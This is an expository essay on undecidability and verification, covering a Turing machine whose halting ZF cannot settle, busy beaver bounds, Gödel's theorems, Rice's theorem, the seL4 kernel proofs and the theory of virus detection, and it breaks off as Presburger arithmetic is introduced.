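Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a short list of axioms about sets, plus patterns that generate more axioms. Mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics from it, including arithmetic, by encoding numbers as sets. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a Turing machine, Z for short, that searches for a contradiction in these axioms. Z applies the rules of logic in every possible way, first to the axioms and then to whatever it has derived, so it eventually derives every theorem of ZF. It halts if it derives 0 = 1, which would happen if ZF contained any contradiction, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Z therefore halts if ZF is inconsistent and runs forever if ZF is consistent. A similar search through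 the axioms that Gottlob Frege published for arithmetic in the 1890s would have halted, because they contain a contradiction, which Bertrand Russell found soon after 1900.

Whether Z halts is one instance of the halting problem. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of axioms cannot prove its own consistency if it contains basic arithmetic and a machine can list its proofs. ZF meets both conditions. A ZF proof that Z runs forever would also prove, in ZF, that ZF is consistent, so no such proof exists if ZF is consistent.

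Many mathematicians work in ZFC, which is ZF plus the axiom of choice. The difference doesn't matter here because, as Yedidia and Aaronson point out, ZF and ZFC prove exactly the same statements about whether Turing machines halt.

### From the halting proof to Gödel's theorems

The program `contrary` from the halting proof also leads to both incompleteness theorems. Oberhoff (2019), in *Incompleteness Ex Machina*, separates Gödel's translation of computation into arithmetic from the incompleteness theorems themselves. Gödel's coding of formulas and proofs as numbers provides the translation. It lets a formal system that deals only with whole numbers express "program p halts on input x" and follow a program's run step by step.

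For the second part, take any system T that can do this and whose proofs a computer can check. One can try to answer halting questions by searching for proofs in T:

```
search(p):
    for every string s, shortest first:
        if s is a proof in T that p halts on its own text:
            return true
        if s is a proof in T that p runs forever on its own text:
            return false

contrary(p):
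    if search(p):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

If T proves only true statements, Turing's theorem implies that it leaves some halting question open. Running `contrary` on its own text identifies one.

Suppose `search` returns "true" because it has found a proof in T that `contrary` halts. Then `contrary` enters its loop after finitely many steps. T can prove that these steps lead to the loop, so T also proves that `contrary` runs forever, and T is inconsistent. Suppose instead that `search` returns "false" because it has found a proof in T that `contrary` runs forever. Then `contrary` halts, and T can prove that it halts, so T is again inconsistent. So if T is consistent, `search` never returns, `contrary` runs forever on its first line, and T proves neither that `contrary` halts nor that it runs forever.

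This is Gödel's first theorem, in a version that J. Barkley Rosser published in 1936. Gödel's own proof needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. The second theorem follows because the argument in the last paragraph can be carried out within T if T contains enough arithmetic. T then proves "if T is consistent, `contrary` runs forever". If T also proved "T is consistent", it would prove that `contrary` runs forever, which a consistent T does not prove. A proof on the personal website defuse.ca starts from a simpler program, which searches only for a proof that it never halts and halts if it finds one.

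The text of `contrary` contains T's proof checker. Adding "`contrary` runs forever" to T as an axiom changes the proof checker, which gives a different `contrary`, and the new system does not settle whether that program halts.

### Shrinking the machine

Gödel's theorem implies that some machine like Z exists but does not show how many states it needs. The smallest possible number matters for the busy beaver function S(n), the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that halts. If Z has k states, a ZF proof of the value of S(k) would allow ZF to prove whether Z halts by simulating it for that many steps. So if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove any value for S(k), or for S(n) at any larger n.

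In his 2016 blog post *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson estimated that directly programming the search for a contradiction would have given a machine with millions of states. He and Adam Yedidia, then his student, instead used a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman about certain infinite graphs, each of whose points is a finite set of fractions. According to Friedman, the statement is true exactly if SRP is consistent, where SRP is ZFC plus axioms asserting that certain enormous infinite sets exist. Since SRP includes ZFC, a proof of Friedman's statement in ZFC would yield a proof that ZFC is consistent. The machine examines finite pieces of the graphs one after another and halts if it finds a counterexample.

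This machine had 340,943 states when compiled in the obvious way. Yedidia and Aaronson then built a machine that writes a program on its tape before interpreting it. This reduced the total to 7,910 states, of which the interpreter uses 3,860 regardless of the program's length.

Using Friedman's statement made the result depend on more than ZF. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Friedman has published no proof that his statement has the property claimed for it. The conclusion that the machine runs forever also rests on the consistency of SRP. The programmer Stefan O'Rear returned to searching directly for a contradiction in ZF. Within hours of Aaronson's announcement he had posted a compact proof checker in Yedidia's programming language, and by the end of the month he had a 748-state machine that performs the search. The machine omits the axiom of regularity. This saves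 space and does no harm, because ZF is known to be consistent if its other axioms are.

| States | Date | Found by | Formal proof listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | no |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | no |
| 745 | 2023 | Johannes Riebel | no |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | no |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | no |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | no |
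| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | yes, in Rocq |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | yes, in Rocq |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | yes, in Rocq |

The last column follows BusyBeaverWiki, whose table also includes a few intermediate sizes. *The Undecidability of BB(748)*, Riebel's 2023 bachelor's thesis, gave the first careful write-up of O'Rear's result and removed three states from the machine. In 2025 Blanchard and colleagues still described the machines with 636 and 432 states as awaiting verification, and the wiki lists no formal proof for either. It links to Rocq proofs for the three smallest machines, which contributors formalised with help from Claude and, in one case, also GPT. Even if those three proofs were flawed, the limit would rise only to a few hundred states.

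In 2016 Aaronson named a formally checked proof linking one machine's halting to the consistency of ZFC as a goal for later work. Such a proof protects against mistakes in the machine's table that no one could find by reading the table, but it cannot show that ZF is consistent.

The smallest n for which ZF fails to prove the value of S(n) therefore lies between 6 and 215. The lower limit comes from the Rocq proof of the value of S(5). According to the wiki, Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF in one technical sense, so a theorem proved in Rocq need not be provable in ZF. However, the S(5) proof uses no technique that goes beyond ZF.

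Nobody knows where in this range the boundary lies. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF cannot determine the value of S(20), and that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, cannot determine S(10). In 2025, after learning how large S(6) is, he wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether he should lower the number in his conjecture to about 7 for ZFC. No one has proved that any machine with fewer than 215 states has halting behavior that ZF cannot settle.

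### The answer and how to prove it

Z either halts or runs forever, whatever ZF proves about it. Most mathematicians are confident that it runs forever, since nobody has found a contradiction in ZF after about a century of heavy use. Running the machine adds almost nothing to this evidence, because machines built this way are extremely slow. Yedidia and Aaronson ran theirs for about a day and it did not halt. A machine they built the same way to test the false claim that every perfect square is less than 5 ran for more than an hour before it reached 3² = 9 and halted.

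Some stronger systems prove that Z runs forever. The most direct is ZF plus the axiom "ZF is consistent", which restates the desired answer. The consistency of ZF also follows from several axioms that set theorists have studied for reasons unrelated to Turing machines. These axioms assert the existence of very large infinite sets. One of the simplest is that there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the sets built up below it satisfy all the axioms of ZF. Axioms that some collection of objects satisfies cannot contradict one another, so ZF is consistent if such a cardinal exists.

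An axiom about a single number would also suffice. Suppose that a machine with n states halts exactly if some theory is inconsistent. Oscar Cunningham observed that Peano arithmetic, with the true value of S(n) added as an axiom, then proves that theory consistent. The proof is to run the machine for S(n) steps and note that it has not stopped. With the true value of S(215), Peano arithmetic could prove the consistency of ZF, a far stronger theory. But nobody could be confident that the value in the axiom was correct without already knowing that the 215-state machine runs forever.

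These stronger systems have limits too. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine whose halting cannot be settled in ZFC with an added axiom about "subtle" cardinals, which are much larger than inaccessible ones. In 2016, a reader of Aaronson's blog asked why unprovability in ZFC should mark a limit of knowledge, when people already know that the machine doesn't halt. Aaronson conceded the point and described "a concentric series of boundaries" instead of a single one, with bolder axioms needed to cross each.

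### Why a proof of independence gives the answer

If a machine halts, its run is a finite calculation, and writing out the steps proves that it halts. The proof may be too long for anyone to write down, but it exists even in weak systems of arithmetic. So if ZF does not prove that a machine M halts, M runs forever, though ZF may not prove that either. A proof that ZF cannot settle whether M halts is therefore also a proof that M runs forever.

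The proof of independence for Z assumes that ZF is consistent, which is the same as assuming that Z runs forever. Anyone who doubts that Z runs forever therefore has equal reason to doubt the independence.

Another reader asked whether ZF might prove that exactly one of two machines halts without settling which one. Aaronson used the asymmetry to show that it can't, if what ZF proves about Turing machines is true. One could run the two machines side by side until one of them stopped, and ZF could then prove that this one halts and the other does not.

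Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent ZF does not prove that Z runs forever, but consistency alone does not prevent ZF from proving, wrongly, that Z halts. Adding the axiom "Z halts" to a consistent ZF gives a consistent system that makes this mistake, because a contradiction in the new system would give a ZF proof that Z runs forever. The new system proves that Z halts at some step, but for each specific number n it also proves, by calculation, that Z has not halted after n steps. These statements can't all be true, but no finite proof derives a contradiction from them. To conclude that ZF proves neither that Z halts nor that it runs forever, we must also assume that ZF proves no false claims that a machine halts. The argument for the program `contrary` does not need this extra assumption.

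There may be halting questions that nobody can ever answer, but nobody can prove that a particular one is unanswerable. Suppose someone proved that no legitimate method could settle whether M halts. Running M is a legitimate method and would succeed if M halted, so the proof would imply that M runs forever. That would settle the question, contradicting what was proved.

The same holds for any conjecture that a counterexample would refute. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, a finite check of one counterexample refutes it in ZF. So a proof that ZF cannot refute Goldbach's conjecture would also prove the conjecture.

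The twin prime conjecture does not work this way. It says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and no finite search could confirm or refute it. The continuum hypothesis is even further from being a question about a program. It says that every infinite set of real numbers can be paired off either with the whole numbers or with all the real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between 1938 and 1963 that ZFC, if consistent, neither refutes nor proves it. Their results do not show whether the hypothesis is true.

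### Whether any statement is absolutely undecidable

Post drew the relevant distinction in the title of "Absolutely Unsolvable Problems and Relatively Undecidable Propositions", an account of his early work that he wrote in 1941 but that was not published until 1965. If the Church–Turing thesis is right, a decision problem with no algorithm is absolutely unsolvable, because no choice of axioms or methods can supply one. A single proposition, such as the one about Z, is undecidable only relative to a particular logic. Post considered it a fundamental question whether some propositions are nevertheless absolutely undecidable, with a definite truth value that no valid logic could establish.

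Gödel gave a partial answer in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in 1951. Suppose that every statement about whole numbers that humans could in principle prove beyond doubt is true. If some machine lists exactly these statements, applying the construction of `contrary` to its list gives a program that runs forever. No human could prove that it runs forever, and no human could prove that it halts, since that is false. Whether it halts would therefore be absolutely undecidable. If no machine lists exactly these statements, then in Gödel's words the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine".

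He called the undecidable questions in the first case diophantine problems, which ask about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations. Mathematicians have since proved that every halting question translates into a question about such an equation. In 2012 Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz constructed an equation that has a solution if and only if a close relative of ZFC is inconsistent, and ZFC cannot settle whether it has one.

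Gödel thought the disjunction had been established, but not either half of it. Privately he favoured the second alternative, since he shared Hilbert's conviction that human reason can answer every mathematical question it can pose. John Lucas and Roger Penrose later tried to prove that no machine matches the human mind. Someone who thinks the brain is a physical system that a computer could simulate will favour the first alternative, and must then accept that some true statements are beyond human proof. The disjunction also implies that people could not identify such a statement by this route, because they would have to know which machine lists everything they can prove, and that its list is true. They would then know that its `contrary` program runs forever, a statement missing from the list of everything they can prove.

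The argument's weak point is its reliance on what human beings "could in principle" prove. Real people will prove only finitely many theorems, and a machine can list any finite collection, so the disjunction is interesting only for an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and makes no errors. The powers of such a person may not be definite enough for a theorem to apply to them.

The logician Solomon Feferman made a related objection in papers of 2006 and 2009. Gödel's argument treats human mathematics as a fixed body of statements that one machine either lists or does not. According to Feferman, mathematicians work with open-ended principles. Induction, for example, applies to any property of whole numbers that they may come to understand, including those not yet formulated. Their reasoning could therefore follow definite rules without being equivalent to a single machine. Feferman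 also doubted that the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value, because he found the idea of an arbitrary set of whole numbers too vague. On that view the hypothesis is not absolutely undecidable in Post's sense, since there is no fact that proofs fail to establish.

Peter Koellner, a philosopher and set theorist, was more optimistic about new axioms. He argued in 2006 that there is a convincing case for axioms about large infinite sets, and that these axioms settle many questions ZFC leaves open, including many about explicitly defined sets of real numbers. They do not settle the continuum hypothesis, but he described ways further axioms might. He concluded that nobody had made a convincing case that any particular statement is absolutely undecidable. Proving that a halting question is absolutely undecidable would itself answer the question.

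## Rice's theorem and the verified seL4 kernel

Programmers usually want to know more than whether a program halts, such as whether it returns the right answer, leaks a password, or crashes on some input. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm answers a question of this sort correctly for every program. Rice's theorem does not rule out proving a particular program correct, though people often think it does. In 2009, for example, an Australian group proved that the C code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, behaves as its specification requires.

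### The theorem and its proof

A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on the program's outputs, with running forever counted as one possible outcome. Returning the square of every whole number is a semantic property, but having fewer than a hundred lines is not. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem is that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can take the text of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether the program has that property.

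Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, treated a program as a way of listing the numbers it outputs, and proved that no algorithm decides any non-trivial property of the listed set. The version about a program's inputs and outputs is now more common and has a short proof.

Suppose that someone has written a function `has_property(p)` that always returns the right answer for some non-trivial semantic property. Let `silent` be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose for now that `silent` lacks the property. Some other program, `good`, has it. The following function then decides the halting problem:

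```
halts(p, x):
    write the text of this program:
        mixed(y):
            run p on x and ignore its output
            return good(y)
    return has_property(mixed)
```

If p halts on x, `mixed` gets past its first line and then does whatever `good` does, so it has the property. If p runs forever on x, `mixed` never gets past its first line, whatever y is, so it behaves like `silent` and lacks the property. `halts` doesn't run p or `mixed`. It only writes out the text of `mixed` and passes it to `has_property`, so it always returns a correct answer. Turing proved that no such function exists, so `has_property` cannot exist either.

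If `silent` has the property, as it does for "never outputs 0", the argument works for the opposite property, "outputs 0 for some input". An algorithm that decides one property would also decide the other if its answers were swapped, so neither algorithm exists.

For example, let the property be "returns the square of its input" and let p be the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. `mixed` runs this search first and then returns y × y. It is a correct squaring program if the conjecture is false, and it never returns if the conjecture is true. A perfect checker of squaring programs would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture. The difficulty comes entirely from the search, which nobody would include in a program for squaring numbers.

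### Particular programs and particular properties

People sometimes read the theorem as a limit on what anyone can learn about a given program. Arbital's *Rice's Theorem*, a page from an online collection of mathematical explanations, has an exact statement of the theorem but adds that, to discover anything about a program's output, "in general the best we can do is simply run the program". Consider this one:

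```
double(x):
    return x + x
```

A line of algebra proves that the program's output is even for every whole-number input. Running the program on a billion inputs would not prove this, because infinitely many inputs would remain. Rice wrote that no general method extracts any information about the set that a program lists, but he added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The Arbital page similarly allows that a procedure might find out whether the programs in some large class are free of bugs.

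Another misreading extends the theorem to every property a program can have. Sakharov's MathWorld entry summarises it as "only trivial properties of programs are algorithmically decidable". This is true only of semantic properties. An algorithm can count a program's lines or check whether its text contains the word "delete". An algorithm can also decide whether a program halts on a given input within ten steps. That property is not semantic, because two programs can give the same outputs even if only one of them halts within ten steps.

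A property that Rice's theorem doesn't cover may still be undecidable. Whether a program ever reaches a certain line is not a semantic property, since a programmer can add a useless line without changing any output. But no algorithm can decide it, because that algorithm would also solve the halting problem. If someone put "run p on x" directly before the line, the program would reach the line exactly if p halts on x.

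### Restricted languages

The proof of Rice's theorem relies on `mixed` being able to run any program p, including one that never stops. Some programming languages do not allow this. In a total language, every loop must count down from a number fixed when the loop begins, so every program halts. Rice's theorem therefore does not automatically apply to such a language. Whether a program returns 5 on input 0 is undecidable for programs in general, but an algorithm can decide it for a total program by running the program and checking the result.

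Other questions remain undecidable in total languages. Take any program p and input x, and consider:

```
watch(n):
    run p on x for n steps
    if p has halted: return 0
    else: return 1
```

This program is legal in a total language, because its loop runs exactly n times. It returns 0 for some n if p halts on x, and for no n otherwise. So no algorithm can determine, for every total program, whether the program ever returns 0. At the end of his paper, Rice proved more generally that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the set of a program's outputs, even if the algorithm only has to be right about programs that always halt. He noted that the same holds for the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is known in advance.

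*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay on the theory of software verification, points out that a programmer could convert any program to a total language, in which every program halts, by giving every loop a counter that starts at 2^100. No computer would ever exhaust the counter, so the program would behave as before and be no easier to understand. A guarantee that programs halt therefore does little by itself to make them easy to check.

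Tighter restrictions on programs do make more questions decidable. If a program has a finite number of possible states, an algorithm can explore all of them. Programs called model checkers have done this since the 1980s to answer questions such as "does every request eventually get a reply?" The essay describes model checking as by far the most widely used method of formal verification in industry. Its obstacle is the time and memory needed to explore the states, since even a thirty-line program can have an enormous number of them.

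### Tools that may be wrong on one side

Rice's theorem rules out a verification tool that accepts every program as input, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Andrei Bulatov's lecture slides, *Rice's Theorem*, end with "It is impossible to automatize software verification", but a tool that meets only two of these conditions is possible, and programmers use such tools every day.

A simple one might look for divisions by zero by keeping track only of the sign of each value: positive, negative, zero, "not negative" or "could be anything". Here are two programs for it to check, both meant for whole numbers:

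```
first(x):                          second(x):
    y = x*x + 1                        y = x*x - x + 1
    return 100 / y                     return 100 / y
```

In the first program, x*x is not negative, so y is positive and the division is safe. The tool establishes this for infinitely many inputs without running the program. In the second program, the tool subtracts a value that could be anything, so it concludes that y could also be anything and warns of a possible division by zero. The warning is a false alarm because x*x − x is never negative for whole numbers, so y is at least 1. The tool could avoid this mistake by keeping more information about each value, but some other harmless program would still trigger a false alarm.

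Such a tool always gives an answer and never approves a program that divides by zero, but it rejects some good programs. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the general theory of such tools, called abstract interpretation, in the 1970s. Type checkers, which many programming languages use to guarantee, for example, that a function returns a number and not text, also reject some programs that would have worked. Rice's theorem implies that some false alarms are unavoidable, but it does not determine how often they occur in the programs that people write.

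Some semantic properties are semi-decidable. The Arbital page gives the example of a program producing an output for at least one input. An algorithm can run the program on 0, 1, 2 and so on, alternating between the runs, and will eventually detect an output if there is one.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover one-sided procedures of this kind, as the Arbital page says, but most of Rice's paper is about them. He proved that if some finite set has a property and a larger set containing it lacks the property, no algorithm can confirm the property for every program that has it. "Lists only even numbers" is an example, because a program that has listed 2, 4 and 8 might list 7 next. "Lists the number 7 at some point" can be confirmed once 7 appears, because later numbers cannot undo it. There may still be an easy proof that an individual program lists only even numbers, as there is for `double`.

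### Writing the proof with the program

Just before his sentence about verification, Bulatov gives the example of Hamiltonian graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines that have a round trip visiting every point exactly once. He correctly concludes that it is undecidable whether a given program recognises exactly these graphs. But someone who needs such a program does not have to evaluate every program. They can write one that tries every order of the points and checks whether each point is connected to the next and the last to the first. It is very slow on large networks, but its correctness proof is only a few lines long because the program follows the definition almost word for word.

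The general approach is to write the program and its proof together, and to abandon any design that is too hard to prove correct. A proof checker then takes the program, the property claimed for it and the proposed proof, and checks each step. This is decidable because a proof has finitely many steps, and each one either follows a rule of logic or does not. A valid proof shows that the program has the property, but an invalid proof does not show whether it does. A checker that requires a proof with every program is therefore a partial decider for the property.

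*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* argues against treating this as a loophole. If writing programs in the right style made proofs easy, one person could write a program in an ordinary language, another could translate it into that style, and every verification problem would be solved. Since that is impossible, the style cannot be what makes proofs easy. This is a good argument against any automatic way of adding proofs to existing programs. It does not apply to a programmer who can replace a program with a different one, and the essay describes people who verify software as doing that, often "severely limiting their program". It also insists that somebody must do the work: "if it's not the computer, it's us". The seL4 project shows how much work that can be.

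### Three descriptions of one kernel

An operating system's kernel runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can compromise everything else on the computer. A microkernel is a kernel made as small as possible. File systems, network software and almost all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, which the kernel keeps separate from one another. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported the first formal proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires. Their kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

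The group worked with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Coq, and described the kernel in it three times:

| Description | What it contains | Lines in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | what each kernel operation does | 4,900 |
| Executable specification | how it does so, with algorithms and data structures | 13,000 |
| C code | the kernel's program text, translated into logic | 15,000 |

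The scheduler, which chooses the program that runs next, illustrates the difference. In the abstract specification, it may pick any program that is ready to run, or none. In the executable specification, it searches the queues from highest priority to lowest and takes the first program that is ready. The C code implements this search with pointers and arrays.

The proof relates the states of each description of the kernel to those of the next, more detailed one. Whenever the more detailed description can take a step, the less detailed one must have a matching step that leads to a related state. The group proved this between the abstract and executable specifications, and again between the executable specification and the C code. Together, the two results show that the C code can do only what the abstract specification permits.

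Most of the work went into invariants, statements that remain true whatever the kernel does. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. The invariants describe a set of states that no operation leaves and in which nothing goes wrong, like the closed sets that settled most of the non-looping busy beaver machines. Klein and colleagues needed more than 150 invariants, and adding a feature could mean proving new ones for every part of the kernel.

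The results include answers to some questions that are undecidable for programs in general. Every call to the kernel finishes and returns control to the program that made it, so the kernel never enters an infinite loop. It never follows an invalid pointer, and no malformed request can subvert it. These conclusions hold for any program run on the kernel, because in the model such programs can change everything they have access to in any way.

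### Effort, and why Rice's theorem allows it

Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, of which about 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into seL4 itself. The complete proof, including libraries, had 200,000 lines. It covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, leaving out the code that starts the system, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel.

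Earlier use and testing had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. In one place, the code compared a value with zero to check whether any device was waiting for attention, although the hardware uses 255 to mean "none".

The programmers also made the kernel easier to verify. They avoided several features of C, including jumps to arbitrary places in the code and calls to functions chosen while the program runs. They let devices interrupt the kernel only at a few points. While proving that the executable specification matched the abstract one, the group changed the two specifications about 500 times, roughly half of them to make the proof easier.

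Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that correctly decides, for every kernel and every specification, whether the kernel meets the specification. The seL4 verification did not use such an algorithm. People worked out why this particular kernel behaves correctly and used Isabelle to check their reasoning, which is a decidable task. They could also change the kernel when their reasoning failed. Someone could write a kernel with an extra operation that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture before it returns, and proving that all of its operations finish would then mean refuting the conjecture. The theorem holds because such programs can be written, but nobody would want an operation like that in a practical kernel.

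In practice, the effort that proofs require limits the method. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, writes that this effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Small changes can also take a lot of work. When the group added a new way of replying to messages, which affected less than 5 per cent of the code, repairing the proof took about a person-year. Klein (2017) described one way to reduce this work, using tools that generate code and its proof together.

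The argument about a program need not come from people either. Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that its AI agents had verified the code behind the encryption in the messaging app Signal. ETV Bharat (2026, in Punjabi) reports that the agents wrote more than six million lines for the proof assistant Lean in four weeks, while human experts reviewed each statement to be proved. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions unsafe. These are the company's own claims. If they hold up, such proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce, which is consistent with Rice's theorem as long as there are some programs whose safety the agents cannot settle.

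### What the seL4 proof assumes

A proof about a program depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. In their 2009 proof for seL4, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, which turns C into processor instructions, was correct, along with the assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware. They conceded that a cynic might say the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They replied that the abstract specification is a third of the length of the C code and uses concepts that are simpler to reason about.

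The group has since reduced these assumptions. For some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled instructions match the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Further proofs show that the specification enforces certain security properties, such as preventing one program from changing another's data without permission. According to Heiser, by March 2026 the kernel had 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and the proofs had well over a million. Carmakers and military users have adopted the kernel, and it runs in electric cars that the Chinese company NIO has sold since 2024.

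The proofs apply only to particular configurations of the kernel running on a single processor core. *sel4 verification*, a 2024 presentation, counted 18 verified configurations out of 32. More have followed. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports a finished proof that the kernel keeps programs' information confidential on 64-bit Arm processors, and a correctness proof, for RISC-V processors, of a version for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks.

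The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* states that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009, despite testing and more than a decade of use. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every category of code that the proofs assume to be correct. The foundation has a stake in this comparison, but it also publishes the defects.

One of them was serious. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a program with enough permissions could crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors by asking the kernel to update the cache for a page of memory that was no longer in use. The fault affected every earlier version, including verified configurations. It did not contradict the proof, which assumes that the cache operations are correct. Klein and colleagues had noted in 2009 that this assumption was true only if the kernel used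 the operations correctly. For the next release, the foundation audited code outside the scope of the proofs and thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the issues it fixed.

Proofs of this kind work best alongside ordinary testing, which can also reveal wrong assumptions. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that Apple drew the same conclusion after verifying parts of its encryption library against the official standards. Verification uncovered a missing step in an early version of a digital signature program. The omission produced wrong output only in rare cases, so testing would probably have missed it.

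### Detecting viruses

The people who wrote seL4 wanted it to be easy to analyse. The author of a computer virus wants the opposite, and this makes a theorem about worst cases more relevant. Fred Cohen, who carried out some of the earliest experiments with viruses as a graduate student, defined a virus as a program that can insert a copy of itself, possibly altered, into other programs. In the mid-1980s he proved that no program detects exactly the viruses. Suppose that `detector` claims to do so. Then someone can write:

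```
contrary_virus:
    if detector(contrary_virus) returns "virus":
        stop
    else:
        insert a copy of contrary_virus into another program
```

A program can run a virus detector on itself and then do the opposite of what the detector predicts. If the detector labels it a virus, the program stops without infecting anything, so it is not a virus. If the detector labels it harmless, the program spreads. If the detector never finishes, the program does nothing, and the detector fails to classify a harmless program. The same construction defeats a halting tester, with "halts" in place of "infects other programs".

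As with the halting problem, the program that a detector misclassifies depends on the detector, so Cohen's theorem does not settle whether each individual virus has some detector that always recognises it.

In 2000 David Chess and Steve White, researchers at IBM, showed that this is not so. They described a virus that changes its form as it spreads:

```
W:
    if check(W) returns true:
        stop
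    else:
        replace check with a randomly chosen program
        insert a copy of the result into another program
```

Here `check` can be any program, so the virus has infinitely many possible forms. A program is infected with W if it has this shape and spreads. Suppose there is a detector for W, and consider the program of this shape that uses the detector as `check`. If the detector returns true, the program stops and is harmless. If it returns false, the program spreads and is infected with W. The detector is wrong either way. This holds even if the detector may return any answer for programs infected with other viruses, because a program that stops at once is not infected with anything.

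The question "Is this program infected with W?" covers infinitely many programs, so it is a decision problem in its own right. The program that defeats a detector still depends on the detector, so even here no single program defeats every detector. Chess and White thought their result had little immediate effect on real virus detection.

The two theorems imply that a real detector must miss some viruses, raise some false alarms or sometimes fail to reach a verdict, but they give no rates for these failures. A scanner that looks for a distinctive piece of text can find every copy of a virus that never changes its form. A company that allows only approved programs to run will block unknown viruses, but also many harmless programs. In practice, detection is difficult less because of either theorem than because virus authors can test their viruses on the available scanners and alter them until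 they pass.

A virus has to modify another program to infect it, and a kernel can prevent this without detecting the virus. In the configurations where the seL4 proofs cover this protection, no program can change another's data without authorisation, provided that whoever sets up the system grants permissions correctly and the assumptions about the hardware hold.

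## Decidable problems that are infeasible, from chess to Presburger arithmetic

Effort can limit what people find out even where no theorem does, as the seL4 proof showed, and so can computing time. A problem is infeasible when a known algorithm solves it but needs more time or memory than anyone could supply. A decidable problem can be infeasible because decidability requires only that the algorithm eventually finishes. An undecidable problem, on the other hand, can be easy on almost all of its instances. With infeasibility, as with undecidability, people mistakenly apply a theorem about a whole collection of questions to a single one.

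### Halting with one kilobyte of memory

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, but a real computer has a fixed amount of memory. A computer with one kilobyte (8,192 bits) has 2^8192 possible states, if that kilobyte includes everything that changes while a program runs, including the record of which instruction comes next. If the computer receives no outside input, each state determines the next, so once a state recurs, the computer repeats itself forever. A program that runs for more than 2^8192 steps must revisit a state. An algorithm can therefore decide whether a program halts on this computer by running it for 2^8192 steps. If the program has not stopped by then, it never will.

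The number 2^8192 is about 10^2466. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had carried out 10^18 steps per second since the Big Bang, together they would have completed fewer than 10^116 steps. A better algorithm detects a repeated state by running two copies of the program, one twice as fast as the other. If the program loops, both copies eventually enter the loop, and the faster one gains on the slower until their states match. This needs only about two kilobytes of memory, but a program can take nearly 10^2466 steps before repeating a state.

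Limiting the memory also changes the question. On this computer, a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture runs out of memory to store n, the number it is testing. Whether it finds a counterexample before then is decidable, but if it doesn't, all the larger even numbers remain untested.

Even if the general method is infeasible, a particular instance can be easy:

```
n = 0
while n < 2^8000:
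    n = n + 1
stop
```

A one-kilobyte program that adds 1 to n until n reaches a fixed limit can take more than 10^2400 steps. It must halt because n eventually reaches the limit, so proving this doesn't require running the program. The proof that the six-state Busy Beaver record-holder halts also avoids simulating every step.

Nobody has proved that every general method for fixed-memory halting must be slow. Computer scientists expect so, but a proof would settle a famous open question, whether every problem that an algorithm can solve in a modest amount of memory also has a fast algorithm. There is a proof for a closely related problem, whether a program halts within a given number of steps. Suppose that someone has written `quick_halts(p, x, t)`, which determines whether p halts on x within t steps and needs far fewer than t steps to do so. Then consider:

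```
contrary(p):
    if quick_halts(p, p, 10^100):
        loop for ever
    else:
        stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, any quick answer from `quick_halts` is wrong. If the answer is "true", `contrary` loops, and if it is "false", `contrary` stops well within 10^100 steps. A tester that is always right must therefore take about 10^100 steps on this question, by which time `contrary` has used up its limit and "false" is correct. Writing the limit takes 101 digits, and each further digit multiplies the time by ten. So for any algorithm that solves this problem, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the length of the question.

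### Presburger arithmetic

Presburger arithmetic consists of the statements about whole numbers that use addition, "equals", "less than", "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is", but not multiplication of one variable by another. One such statement is that 3-cent and 5-cent coins can pay every amount from 8 cents upwards:

```
for every x, if x > 7, there are a and b with x = a+a+a+b+b+b+b+b
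```

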